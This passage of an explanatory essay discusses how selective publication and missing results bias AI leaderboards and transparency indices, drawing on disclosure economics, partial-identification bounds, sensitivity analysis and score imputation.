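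A correction of 0.9 points matters because new models often take the lead by less. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading group because the test couldn't reliably separate them. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In 12 of them, several models shared the leading group.

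To check the method, they picked a winner using half of each benchmark's tasks and measured its performance on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one larger pool. Real software tasks may be related, but the corrections on SWE-bench changed little when Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks in other ways. The method also treats the list of models as fixed, which is a more serious limitation for private testing. It corrects for competition among the 173 listed entries but not for variants that developers tried and discarded.

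On a fixed test, unlike on the Arena, all the variants answer the same questions, so they share some of their luck. Shared luck doesn't affect which variant scores best, so picking the best one inflates the score less. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of r, the inflation falls to a(N) × σ × √(1 − r). For a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks, σ is about 1.8 points. The best of ten equally good variants would then score 2.8 points too high if their errors were independent, and 1.4 points too high if the correlation were 0.75. New votes dilute the inflation on the Arena, but on a fixed test it stays in the table until someone tests the model on new tasks.

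## What a refusal to disclose tells an observer

Readers don't know that anything is missing when a developer privately tests many versions and publishes only the best. But if the developer visibly declines to publish a result or answer a question, they can draw a conclusion from the refusal. Two economists studied how unfavorable that conclusion should be. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a seller who knows a product's quality and buyers who do not. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. Both found that, under certain conditions, buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent, so sellers reveal the truth.

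### How silence unravels

Grossman's example is a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer can count them after the purchase, so the buyer would discover a false label. A seller who promises at least six apples must then have exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty.

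A developer with a test score between 0 and 100 is in the seller's position if all of these premises hold:

- The developer has a result, and observers know that it has one.
- The developer cannot publish a false result without being caught.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Everyone agrees which results are better, and the developer wants observers to think as well of its system as possible.
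- Observers notice that a result is missing and ask themselves why.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and all developers start out silent. Observers can only assume that each one has the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too, which lowers the average of the silent to 12.5. After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 1 are still silent. Developers who can foresee these steps will publish at once, and only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

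Grossman stressed that this works even on a monopolist who will never deal with the customer again. If every premise held, a law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. In Milgrom's model, a salesman may conceal any of several facts but may not misstate them, and the customer's best response is "extreme skepticism". That result holds only if the customer can tell that something is missing, so it offers no protection against secret testing of many versions.

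### Removing one premise at a time

Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the result helps its competitors. A developer with score q gets q − 10 if it publishes. If all developers below some threshold t stay silent, observers credit them with their average, t/2. The developer at the threshold is indifferent between the two choices:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

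Developers below 20 therefore stay silent. The threshold is always twice the cost, so nobody publishes once the cost reaches 50 points.

Observers may also doubt whether the developer has a result at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that would not help a competitor. His best-known answer is that investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the managers know nothing or know something bad, so managers disclose only part of what they know. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this answer mathematically.

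Let p be the chance that a developer has a result, and suppose that this chance has nothing to do with how good its system is. The silent group then contains developers without a result, who average 50, and developers with a result below t, who average t/2. The developer at the threshold gets t if it publishes and the average of the silent group if it doesn't:

t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

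The solution is t = 100 × [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)]/p. With p = 0.5, the threshold is about 41. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no result, about 21 hide one and 29 publish. A reader who assumes that a silent developer is hiding a bad result would usually be wrong, because 50 of the roughly 71 silent developers have no result. As observers become surer that a result exists, a smaller share of the developers with results hide them. The threshold falls to 24 at p = 0.9 and to 9 at p = 0.99.

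Finally, observers may naively treat silence as uninformative and credit a silent developer with 50. Every developer below 50 then gains by staying silent. If only a share s of observers are naive and the rest credit silent developers with their true average, the threshold is 100s/(1 + s). When a quarter of observers are naive, developers below 20 stay silent, the same threshold as when publishing carries a 10-point penalty.

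| Change to the premises | Developers with a result who stay silent | True average of all silent developers | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None above 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Publishing costs 10 points | Below 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Half of developers have no result | Below 41 | 41 | 71 |
| A quarter of observers are naive | Below 20 | 10 | 60 |
| All observers are naive | Below 50 | 25 | 75 |

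The true average is 50 in every row, so the published average is up to 25 points too high.

In laboratory experiments, people deciding what to disclose act as if some observers were naive. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender held private information and decided whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Professional buyers may be warier than laboratory players, but like other readers of leaderboards they rarely get such feedback, because missing scores seldom come out later.

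### Which premises hold for AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products depend on. A company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, such as the sources of its training data or the energy used in training. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. If all the premises held, every company would score near the top.

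Observers can be sure that a company has an answer to only some questions. A company can find out what data it trained on and whether it has a whistleblowing policy, so silence on these subjects is hard to excuse. But it may never have run a particular bias test. Developers hardly ever say which tests they skipped, so observers may be unable to tell a company that is withholding a bad score from one that never ran the test.

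Publishing a false result is risky for a company when outsiders can easily repeat the test, as they can for many benchmarks on public models. Outsiders can also measure a missing score on these benchmarks themselves, so they need the unravelling argument less. They need it most for facts inside the company, where they are least able to catch a false answer.

Companies often have something to lose by publishing. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about training data, training compute (the amount of computation used), how people use their models and the effects on the economy. Data and compute are a developer's main inputs, so competitors would like to know about them. A list of data sources could also help copyright holders in court, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. If every company has enough to lose, all of them stay silent, and readers can't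 infer that any one of them is worse than the others.

Companies also differ in how much they want to look good. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Unravelling stops early if a company only wants to avoid a very low rank. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions than consumers, which would fit the theory. These companies may also have less to lose by being open.

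Observers don't always agree on what a good result is. On a test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, a reader who wanted to assume the worst about a missing score would not know whether to assume it was high or low.

### Why the transparency average rose and fell

The average score in the index rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41. The three editions differ in more than the companies' behaviour, so these changes may not reflect a brief improvement followed by a return to secrecy.

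| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public material | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the team | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13, of 23 contacted | The companies for 7, the index team for 6 | New set of 100 | 40.69 | 95 |

The indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but the team began asking companies to submit reports, in which they could publish facts that had not been public before. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, four points above the 2023 figure. The change of method therefore explains most of the rise, but the rise is still real, since every company scored in both years published more.

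The new answers are also evidence about the earlier silence. Several companies reported that they used no human labour to create their training data. In 2023 these companies had not mentioned that they had no data workers, and an observer who assumed they were hiding mistreatment would have been wrong. This agrees with the interview evidence that companies neglect some subjects even when they have no bad result to hide.

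The fall from 2024 to 2025 is harder to interpret because the companies, the method and the indicators all changed. Five companies from 2024 were no longer included, and four were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The new companies averaged about 22, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues give. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

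Following the same companies from one edition to the next removes the effect of newcomers and departures. Wan and colleagues list six whose scores fell:

| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Source of the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Company |
| Google | −6 | Company |
| OpenAI | −14 | Company |
| Meta | −29 | Company |
| Anthropic | −5 | Index team |
| Mistral | −37 | Index team |

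The average loss was 15.5 points, but the list exaggerates the general decline because it leaves out the three companies at the top of the 2025 table. One of them, IBM, scored higher than any company had in 2024.

Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 12.75 points on average, so the change in who gathered the information can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic and Mistral lost 21 points on average after they stopped submitting reports, but that comparison is weak because it includes only two companies, whose losses differed widely.

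The new indicators could explain much of what remains. Wan and colleagues added questions about how companies acquire data and how people use their models, and merged many older questions, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. To separate this effect from real changes in disclosure, someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although the index still asks about all three.

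A reader can also infer something when a company submits no report. In the 2025 scores, all three companies in the bottom group (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) left the index team to write their reports, while all three in the top group wrote their own. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to effort. A company that writes its own report can point to facts that outsiders would miss and publish new information.

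Anthropic submitted nothing, yet it scored higher than OpenAI, which made a submission. Anthropic disclosed enough to earn a point on every indicator where OpenAI earned one, except those on bug bounties and data deletion policy. A company's refusal to fill in a form is therefore weak evidence about how much it discloses elsewhere.

### Companies that did not answer a safety survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence about 37 indicators in six subject areas. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, many of them about protection for whistleblowers. Five answered. Their overall grades, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+), were all higher than those of the companies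 that did not:

| Answered | Score | Did not answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | xAI | 0.65 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Mistral | 0.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | | |

The five companies that answered have an average grade of 1.83, and those that didn't have an average of 0.58. If answering were unrelated to the grade, the five that answered would take the top five places, as they did, only once in 126 times. This fits the idea that companies with worse practices stay silent, but the grades are not an independent check, because answering can raise a company's grade.

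Part of that effect is direct, because answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area. The experts chose their own weights, but if they had weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this indicator would have added 0.43 to the grade for that area and about 0.07 to the overall score. That is enough to put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but it is a very small part of the 1.25-point gap between the two groups.

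Companies that answer the survey also give the experts more to credit. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta got some credit for details they gave in the survey or for related policies they had published. A company that had an equally good policy but disclosed nothing would have got none. Yet answering did not guarantee a better grade. Z.ai answered the survey and got an F on governance, the area that includes whistleblowing, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and got a D−.

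The institute has no fixed rule for missing evidence, and the experts disagreed about how to treat it. On the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F, so in practice the lack of evidence counted as nearly zero. The institute acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

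xAI's silence is more informative than that of a company that had never taken part. According to the institute, this was the first time since the first edition that xAI had failed to answer. The survey had changed little, so xAI probably had most of the answers to hand. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the previous edition. Staff shortages or a dispute with the institute could still explain xAI's decision. Its fall from fourth place to seventh is no proof that it had something to hide, since the experts also criticised its published tests and the sexual images that its model had generated.

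Silence may also mean different things in different countries. The institute notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because they deal with their own regulators through other channels. A foreign non-profit's survey may matter less to DeepSeek than to Anthropic. But Z.ai participated, so this explanation doesn't apply to every Chinese company. It also can't explain the silence of xAI, which is American, or Mistral, which is French.

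Readers who see only a ranking don't know that some companies refused to answer, so they can't be sceptical about the refusal. Publishing the companies' names at least tells readers about it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported on the index, named all four companies that didn't answer.

### Should silence score zero?

When an organiser scores a missing result as zero, naive readers act like the sceptical buyers in the unravelling argument. Suppose that readers accept the zero and a developer publishes only if this raises the score they assign it by more than 10 points. The developer then publishes any score above 10, rather than only scores above 20. In the other example, where half of the developers have no result, every developer that has one publishes it, and the average published score falls from 71 to the true value of 50.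 Some developers without a result may also decide to run the test.

The rule also protects companies that are candid about bad news. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders finished their tests only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for a period. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. It did not recommend this to the other companies, though some of them may do the same thing or worse. OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, but a company that noticed only the recommendation would conclude that leaving such questions blank is safer.

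Zero is usually a false estimate of the missing score. In the same example, the developers without a result would average 50 if someone tested them. If the organiser counted them as zeros, the overall average would be 25, which is 25 points too low. Organisers can avoid this error by using the zero as a penalty in the ranking and leaving it out of averages and trends. Developers without a result would still rank too low, which is hard on a small company that can't afford the test.

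A penalty for silence also makes false answers more attractive. In Grossman's argument the buyer catches every lie, but the institute can't check most of what companies tell it, so a company with no safety team could gain by claiming to have one.

Scoring a missing result as zero would give a system the best possible score on a test that counts successful attacks or measures energy use. The organiser could assign 100% on an attack test instead, but energy use has no natural maximum, so any penalty there would be arbitrary.

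When an index measures disclosure itself, a company that doesn't disclose its training compute should score zero on that indicator, whatever its reasons. The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies this rule even when every company fails an indicator. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate its model, so none got the point. The Future of Life Institute instead concentrated its indicators on subjects where it could find differences between companies. It does not grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. With this approach, companies can avoid a bad grade on a subject if they all refuse to discuss it.

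Even in an index of disclosure, a company that ignores the organiser should not automatically get zero overall. Wan and colleagues scored six companies from public material alone, and each got at least 14. They also contacted ten companies that they did not score. Entering all ten as zeros would have lowered the 2025 average from 41 to 23.

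## What can be concluded without knowing the missing scores

Entering every missing score as zero shows how low the true average could be, though the resulting average is usually wrong. Entering the highest possible score instead shows how high the true average could be. Economists call these two results bounds. They are a sensible starting point because they require no assumption about why data are missing, as the economist Charles Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

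### Twenty systems, six of them untested

Suppose 20 systems are on the market. A safety leaderboard has tested 14 of them, and 12 passed, so it publishes a pass rate of 12/14, or 86%. If all six untested systems would fail, the true rate is 12/20, or 60%. If all six would pass, it is 18/20, or 90%. The true rate must therefore lie between 60% and 90%.

In general, if a share f of the systems has been tested and a share p of those passed, then

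f × p ≤ true pass rate ≤ f × p + (1 − f)

The range is as wide as the missing share, which is 30 percentage points here. If 30% of scores on a scale from 0 to 100 are missing, the range for the average score is also 30 points. With results missing, average energy use has no upper bound, because energy use has no maximum.

The published 86% is close to the top of the range, so it could be 26 points too high but only 4 points too low. If readers need a single number, the midpoint of the range, 75%, is safer because it can't be wrong by more than 15 points. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that the midpoint has the smallest worst-case error.

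Bounds require correct published results and a known number of systems. The results are unreliable if a developer tests many private variants and publishes the luckiest score, and the number of systems is unknown if the organiser can't list those on the market.

### Differences, ranks and the worst system

Suppose ten of the 20 systems are closed and ten are open, and the leaderboard tested seven of each. All seven closed systems passed, and five of the seven open ones did. The published pass rates are 100% for closed systems and 71% for open ones, a gap of 29 points. But the pass rate among all ten closed systems could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and among all ten open systems from 50% to 80%. The closed systems' pass rate could therefore be as much as 50 points higher than the open systems' or as much as 10 points lower.

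The range for the difference is 60 points wide because the widths of the two separate ranges add up. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, warns that worst-case bounds on the difference between two treatments often include zero for this reason.

A tested system's rank depends on how many untested systems would beat it. The top system among the 14 tested could rank anywhere from first to seventh of 20, and the bottom one anywhere from 14th to 20th.

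Bounds are least helpful for the worst system's score. If the lowest published score is 40 out of 100, the lowest score among all 20 systems could be anything from 0 to 40, even if only one system is untested.

Scores nearer the middle of the ranking are easier to bound. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives the rule for quantiles. For the score that separates the lowest share α of systems from the rest, the data give a useful lower limit only if the tested share is above 1 − α, and a useful upper limit only if it is at least α. With 70% tested, the median has both limits, but the score that separates the bottom 10% has no useful lower limit, since the untested systems could fill all the lowest places.

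### Assumptions that narrow the range

An organiser who knows something about the untested systems can rule out part of the range. The table shows how different assumptions would affect the range in the example.

| Assumption about the six untested systems | Pass rate of all 20 | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–90% | A complete list of systems |
| They pass no more often than tested systems | 60–85% | Evidence that weaker systems tend to stay out |
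| At least half of them pass | 75–90% | Results for very similar systems |
| Their pass rate is within 20 points of the tested systems' rate | 80–90% | Past gaps between systems tested early and late |
| Two are missing at random, and the other four could do anything | About 69–89% | A record of why each system is missing |
| All six are missing at random | About 86% | A random choice of which systems to test |

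Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are harder to defend, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

The plausible assumption that untested systems do no better than tested ones narrows this range only slightly, lowering the top from 90% to 85% and leaving the bottom at 60%. It narrows the range more when the published rate is low.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses a similar assumption, that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. This was probably true because health services mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near a known case. By 6 April 2020, Italy had tested 1.2% of its population. The assumption narrowed the possible range for Italy's infection rate from almost 99 percentage points wide to between 0.3% and 51%.

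With leaderboards, there is seldom such a clear reason to expect a gap in one direction. On a test of hacking ability, for example, the assumption would probably have been false for Mythos, which Anthropic held back as too dangerous.

Raising the bottom of the range requires evidence that the untested systems would not score too badly. Late entrants can provide some, though the systems still missing may be worse. Records of why systems are missing can also help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi that recorded different reasons for missing test results. Assuming that results missing for some of those reasons are missing at random, and assuming nothing about the rest, gives a narrower range than assuming nothing about any of them, but a wider one than the single estimate from assuming that all are missing at random.

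An organiser can also learn more about the true pass rate by sending reminders to the developers of ten randomly chosen systems. Suppose nine of these systems are then tested and seven pass. The true pass rate for all ten is between 70% and 80%, depending on whether the untested system would pass. Of the ten systems whose developers got no reminder, five are tested and all pass, which gives a range of 50% to 100%. In total, 14 systems are still tested and 12 pass, so the published rate is 86%. The reminder is an instrument, meaning that it affects whether a system gets tested but not how well it would do. If the two groups have the same true pass rate, that rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 70% and 80%, and the published rate is too high. With only ten systems in each group, though, the true rates could easily differ by chance, so an organiser would need many more systems to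 rely on this method.

### How bad would the missing scores have to be?

An organiser can work out how bad the missing scores would have to be to overturn a conclusion, such as that at least 75% of the 20 systems pass. This avoids having to defend one assumption about the missing scores. It is a form of sensitivity analysis, and the point where the conclusion changes is called the tipping point.

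| Untested systems that would fail | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of all 20 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% |

The conclusion holds only if no more than three of the untested systems would fail. If each had the same one-in-seven chance of failing as the tested systems, the chance of four or more failures would be about 0.5%. If each had an even chance of failing, it would be 34%. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe if systems are missing for reasons unrelated to their scores, and doubtful if developers keep out systems they expect to do poorly.

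For larger tables and average scores, organisers can rearrange the earlier formula for the error in an average. Let δ be the difference between the missing systems' average and the tested systems' average. Then

overall average = tested average + (1 − f) × δ

Statisticians call this a pattern-mixture model because it mixes two groups with different patterns of missing data. At δ = 0, the untested systems have the same average as the tested ones. In the example, the overall pass rate is 75% when δ is (75 − 85.7)/0.3, or about −36 points, which means that half of the untested systems pass. The published scores alone don't determine δ, so estimating the missing scores requires further assumptions.

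Medical researchers use the same method when patients drop out of trials. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a trial of speech therapies, commits the researchers to calling a result equivocal if a plausible δ would overturn it. *Comparison of bone augmentation techniques in the mandibular posterior region*, a plan for a dental trial, specifies four shifts, from 0.25 to 1 millimetre of bone. The researchers will first apply them only to the treatment they expect to do better, so the check works against their hypothesis. They will then increase the shift in steps of 0.1 millimetres until the conclusion changes.

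When a conclusion compares two groups, both can have missing scores, so the analyst has to vary two shifts, one for each group. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* uses a two-way tipping-point analysis to do this. In the earlier comparison, three closed and three open systems are untested. The closed systems lose their lead only if the untested open systems get at least two more passes than the untested closed ones.

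### What a leaderboard could publish

A leaderboard could report all this in a few lines if its organisers followed a short procedure:

1. List every system in the population on a stated date, and record why each untested one is missing.
2. Before seeing the results, state the conclusion that readers will care about and the range of δ that seems plausible.
3. Publish the bounds beside the usual score.
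4. Publish any narrower range together with the assumption behind it and the evidence for that assumption.
5. Publish the tipping point, and say whether it falls within the plausible range.

In the example, the published note could read: "Of 20 systems, 12 passed, 2 failed and 6 were not tested. The overall pass rate is between 60% and 90%. It is at least 75% unless four or more of the untested systems would fail."

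Step 2 matters because an organiser who already knows the tipping point could choose a plausible range that just excludes it. The range should come from outside evidence, such as the results of systems that entered late. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends interpreting the size of a shift by comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients, instead of relying on a fixed cut-off.

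### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954. Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

The complaint that the bounds are too wide is fair when most of the data are missing. Stanford HAI looked for 63 responsible AI results, and developers had published only 8 of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bounds on the average of all 63 would be 87 points wide. But Kearns lacked complete results for only 4% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the bounds on their average would be 4 points wide.

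Whether a range is too wide also depends on the question. Knowing that between 60% and 90% of the 20 systems pass is enough to conclude that most pass, but not that at least three quarters do.

*Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) tested whether AI models could recognise an object from its outline when the outline was filled with an unrelated scene. On 500 images, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna scored 51.4% if missing answers count as wrong and 51.6% if they count as right. People averaged 69.8% on the same images, so missing answers can't explain why the model did worse.

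The bounds were much less helpful in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), which tested whether AI agents recognise tasks that they are likely to get wrong. An outside control that made agents hand over such tasks cut the rate of confident failures by 72.9% in the complete results. Weighting those results to allow for the missing ones also gave 72.9%. But the reduction was 55.5% when Wang counted missing results as incorrect, and between 12.3% and 77.8% under a moderate departure from missing at random. The control seems to help, but a buyer who needs to halve the rate of confident failures can't tell whether it would do so.

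Researchers who study search engines face a similar problem when people have judged only some of the results. According to *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026), which applies Manski's bounds to comparisons between ranking programs, earlier work had already bounded the gap between two rankings in this situation. All these examples concern missing answers or judgements. No public leaderboard seems to publish bounds that allow for systems it hasn't tested.

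### Why a confidence interval is not enough

An ordinary confidence interval allows for luck in which systems or questions end up in a sample. It assumes that the missing systems are like the tested ones, so it can be very narrow even when many systems are missing:

| Systems | Tested | Passed | Published rate with 95% margin | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 120 | 86% ± 6 | 60–90% |
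| 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 86% ± 2 | 60–90% |
| 20,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | 86% ± 0.6 | 60–90% |

This is the big data paradox again: more data shrink the margin but not the bounds.

Dominitz and Manski give an extreme example from a US election poll in summer 2024, in which only 1.4% of the voters contacted took part. Among respondents who chose Donald Trump or Joe Biden, the usual calculation gave Trump 54.4%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about non-respondents, the estimate was 50.1% with a margin of 49.3 points, which is a worst-case typical error rather than a 95% interval. On the assumption that support for Trump was 0 to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, the estimate was 49.5% with a margin of about 5 points.

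Rank intervals should also account for untested systems. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) describes how to calculate intervals for models' ranks, but it assumes that every model has taken every test. If such an interval placed a system between first and third among the 14 tested, its rank among all 20 could be anywhere from first to ninth, because the six untested systems might all score higher.

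A result can withstand missing answers and sampling error separately but not together. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether language models' earlier verdicts on a series of items affected their later ones. The average effect was −0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to −0.13. About 7% of the answers were unusable. Filling them in with the most extreme values in each direction moved the effect to −0.32 or −0.025, so missing answers alone could not reverse its direction. But if the −0.025 estimate has roughly the same margin of error as the original, 0.04, its interval includes zero.

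## Filling in and correcting missing scores

Bounds can be too wide to act on, and a reader who wants a single estimate has to assume something about why scores are missing. Analysts can drop the incomplete data, weight the published scores, predict the missing scores from other scores, or model the decision to publish. Dropping, weighting and predicting can give biased estimates when developers withhold scores because they are low. Modelling the decision to publish can correct for this, but it requires information that leaderboards rarely have.

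### Using only complete cases

In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) measured how repetitive and padded the writing of 18 models is. They asked each model to do 112 writing tasks ten times each, which should have produced 20,160 texts, but 232 (1.15%) were missing. They first scored each model on the texts they had, then rescored all the models on only the tasks for which every model had a full set (a complete-case analysis). The best and worst models stayed the same, and seven in the middle changed rank, each within the margin of error for its rank.

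Some models were missing far more than 1.15% of their texts. Muse Spark 1.1 lacked 140 texts, or 12.5% of its total, including every text for five of the 27 essay tasks. It still had the best essay score of any model. GPT-5.6 Luna lacked 77 of its 270 workplace-chat texts.

Rescoring on shared tasks removes one source of error, because no model can gain from skipping hard tasks. But it assumes that the models' relative performance is the same on the dropped tasks as on the shared ones. If Muse Spark's missing texts were so long that the requests timed out, its score for padding would be too good in both versions of the ranking. Roongta and colleagues plan to record failed requests in future runs, which would help answer such questions.

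Complete-case analysis is practical when 1% of the data are missing, but public tables of benchmark scores have very few complete cases. In a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, but only seven with scores on the same ten and six with scores on the same 13.

Ranking models on a few selected benchmarks and dropping the rest wastes useful evidence. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They ranked the models using ten selected benchmarks, then using all available benchmarks, and compared each ranking with results on benchmarks they had set aside. Among models with at least three of the ten selected scores, the average rank correlation with the set-aside results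 was 0.80 using the ten benchmarks and 0.84 using all available benchmarks.

### Weighting by the chance of publication

An analyst who knows that some kinds of system are less likely to have published scores can give more weight to the ones that do. Let πᵢ be the chance that system i has a published score, given its visible features. As before, Rᵢ is 1 if the score is public and 0 if it isn't, and Yᵢ is the score. The weighted average is

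Σ(RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(Rᵢ/πᵢ)

In the earlier example, an organiser tested all 20 models from large developers but only a random 20 of the 80 from small ones. Each tested model from a large developer therefore gets a weight of 1, and each from a small developer gets a weight of 4. The weighted average is again 54, the true figure.

This works because a system with a one-in-four chance of publication appears a quarter of the time and counts four times when it does. Every system must have some chance of publication, because no weight can make up for a group that never appears. Among systems with the same visible features, the chance of publication must also not depend on the score.

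Suppose the second condition fails. Half of the 80 models from small developers would score 60 and half would score 40, but their developers publish 16 of the good results and only four of the poor ones. The published results from small developers then average 56, although the true average is 50. The analyst still sees 20 results out of 80 and uses a weight of 4, which gives an overall estimate of 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 56 = 58.8. This is closer to the true 54 than the plain average of 63, but it is still too high because weighting corrects only for the difference between large and small developers, and small developers published more of their good results than their poor ones.

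### Predicting scores from other scores

A model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on others, so an analyst can try to fill the gaps in a table from the scores around them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program called BenchPress to do this. It works in five steps:

1. **Collect.** They began with the table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks described earlier, which was 7.6% full.
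2. **Filter.** They merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of 11,172 cells filled, or 23.3%.
3. **Transform.** BenchPress converts each percentage s to ln(s/(100 − s)), so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. It then rescales each benchmark to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
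4. **Fit.** It gives every model two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and every benchmark two numbers, b₁ and b₂. It chooses them to match the known scores as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values that discourages it from fitting noise.
5. **Convert back.** It reverses the transformations to express each prediction as an ordinary score.

The formula in the fourth step is

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

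A model's offset is its average minus the overall average, and a benchmark's offset is defined the same way. The products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ let a model do better on some kinds of test than others. Statisticians call this matrix completion with two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two because other numbers of factors predicted hidden scores less well. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation between models in the complete blocks. In their analysis of the filled-in table, one factor was general ability, and the other separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

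In repeated tests with some of each model's published scores hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores from the rest. Its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing the benchmark's average for every model. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92% of the time.

The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the errors were larger, some of them much larger. Intervals wide enough to contain 90% of the hidden scores were about 27 points across. Predictions this imprecise may be good enough to decide which tests are worth running, but they can't distinguish between leading models that differ by a point or two.

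Safety scores may be particularly hard to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos paired each benchmark in the table with the one whose results correlated most closely with its own, and the median correlation was 0.97. The lowest was 0.62, between the only suite labelled "Safety" and a coding test. One suite is little evidence, but it suggests that a table of mostly capability scores is a poor basis for predicting missing safety scores.

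The share of missing scores is also growing. By August 2026 the full collection had 283 models and 712 benchmarks, but scores for only 4.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. After the same filtering, the table was 15.0% full, yet the median error on hidden scores was slightly lower, at 4.4 points.

### Hidden scores and withheld scores

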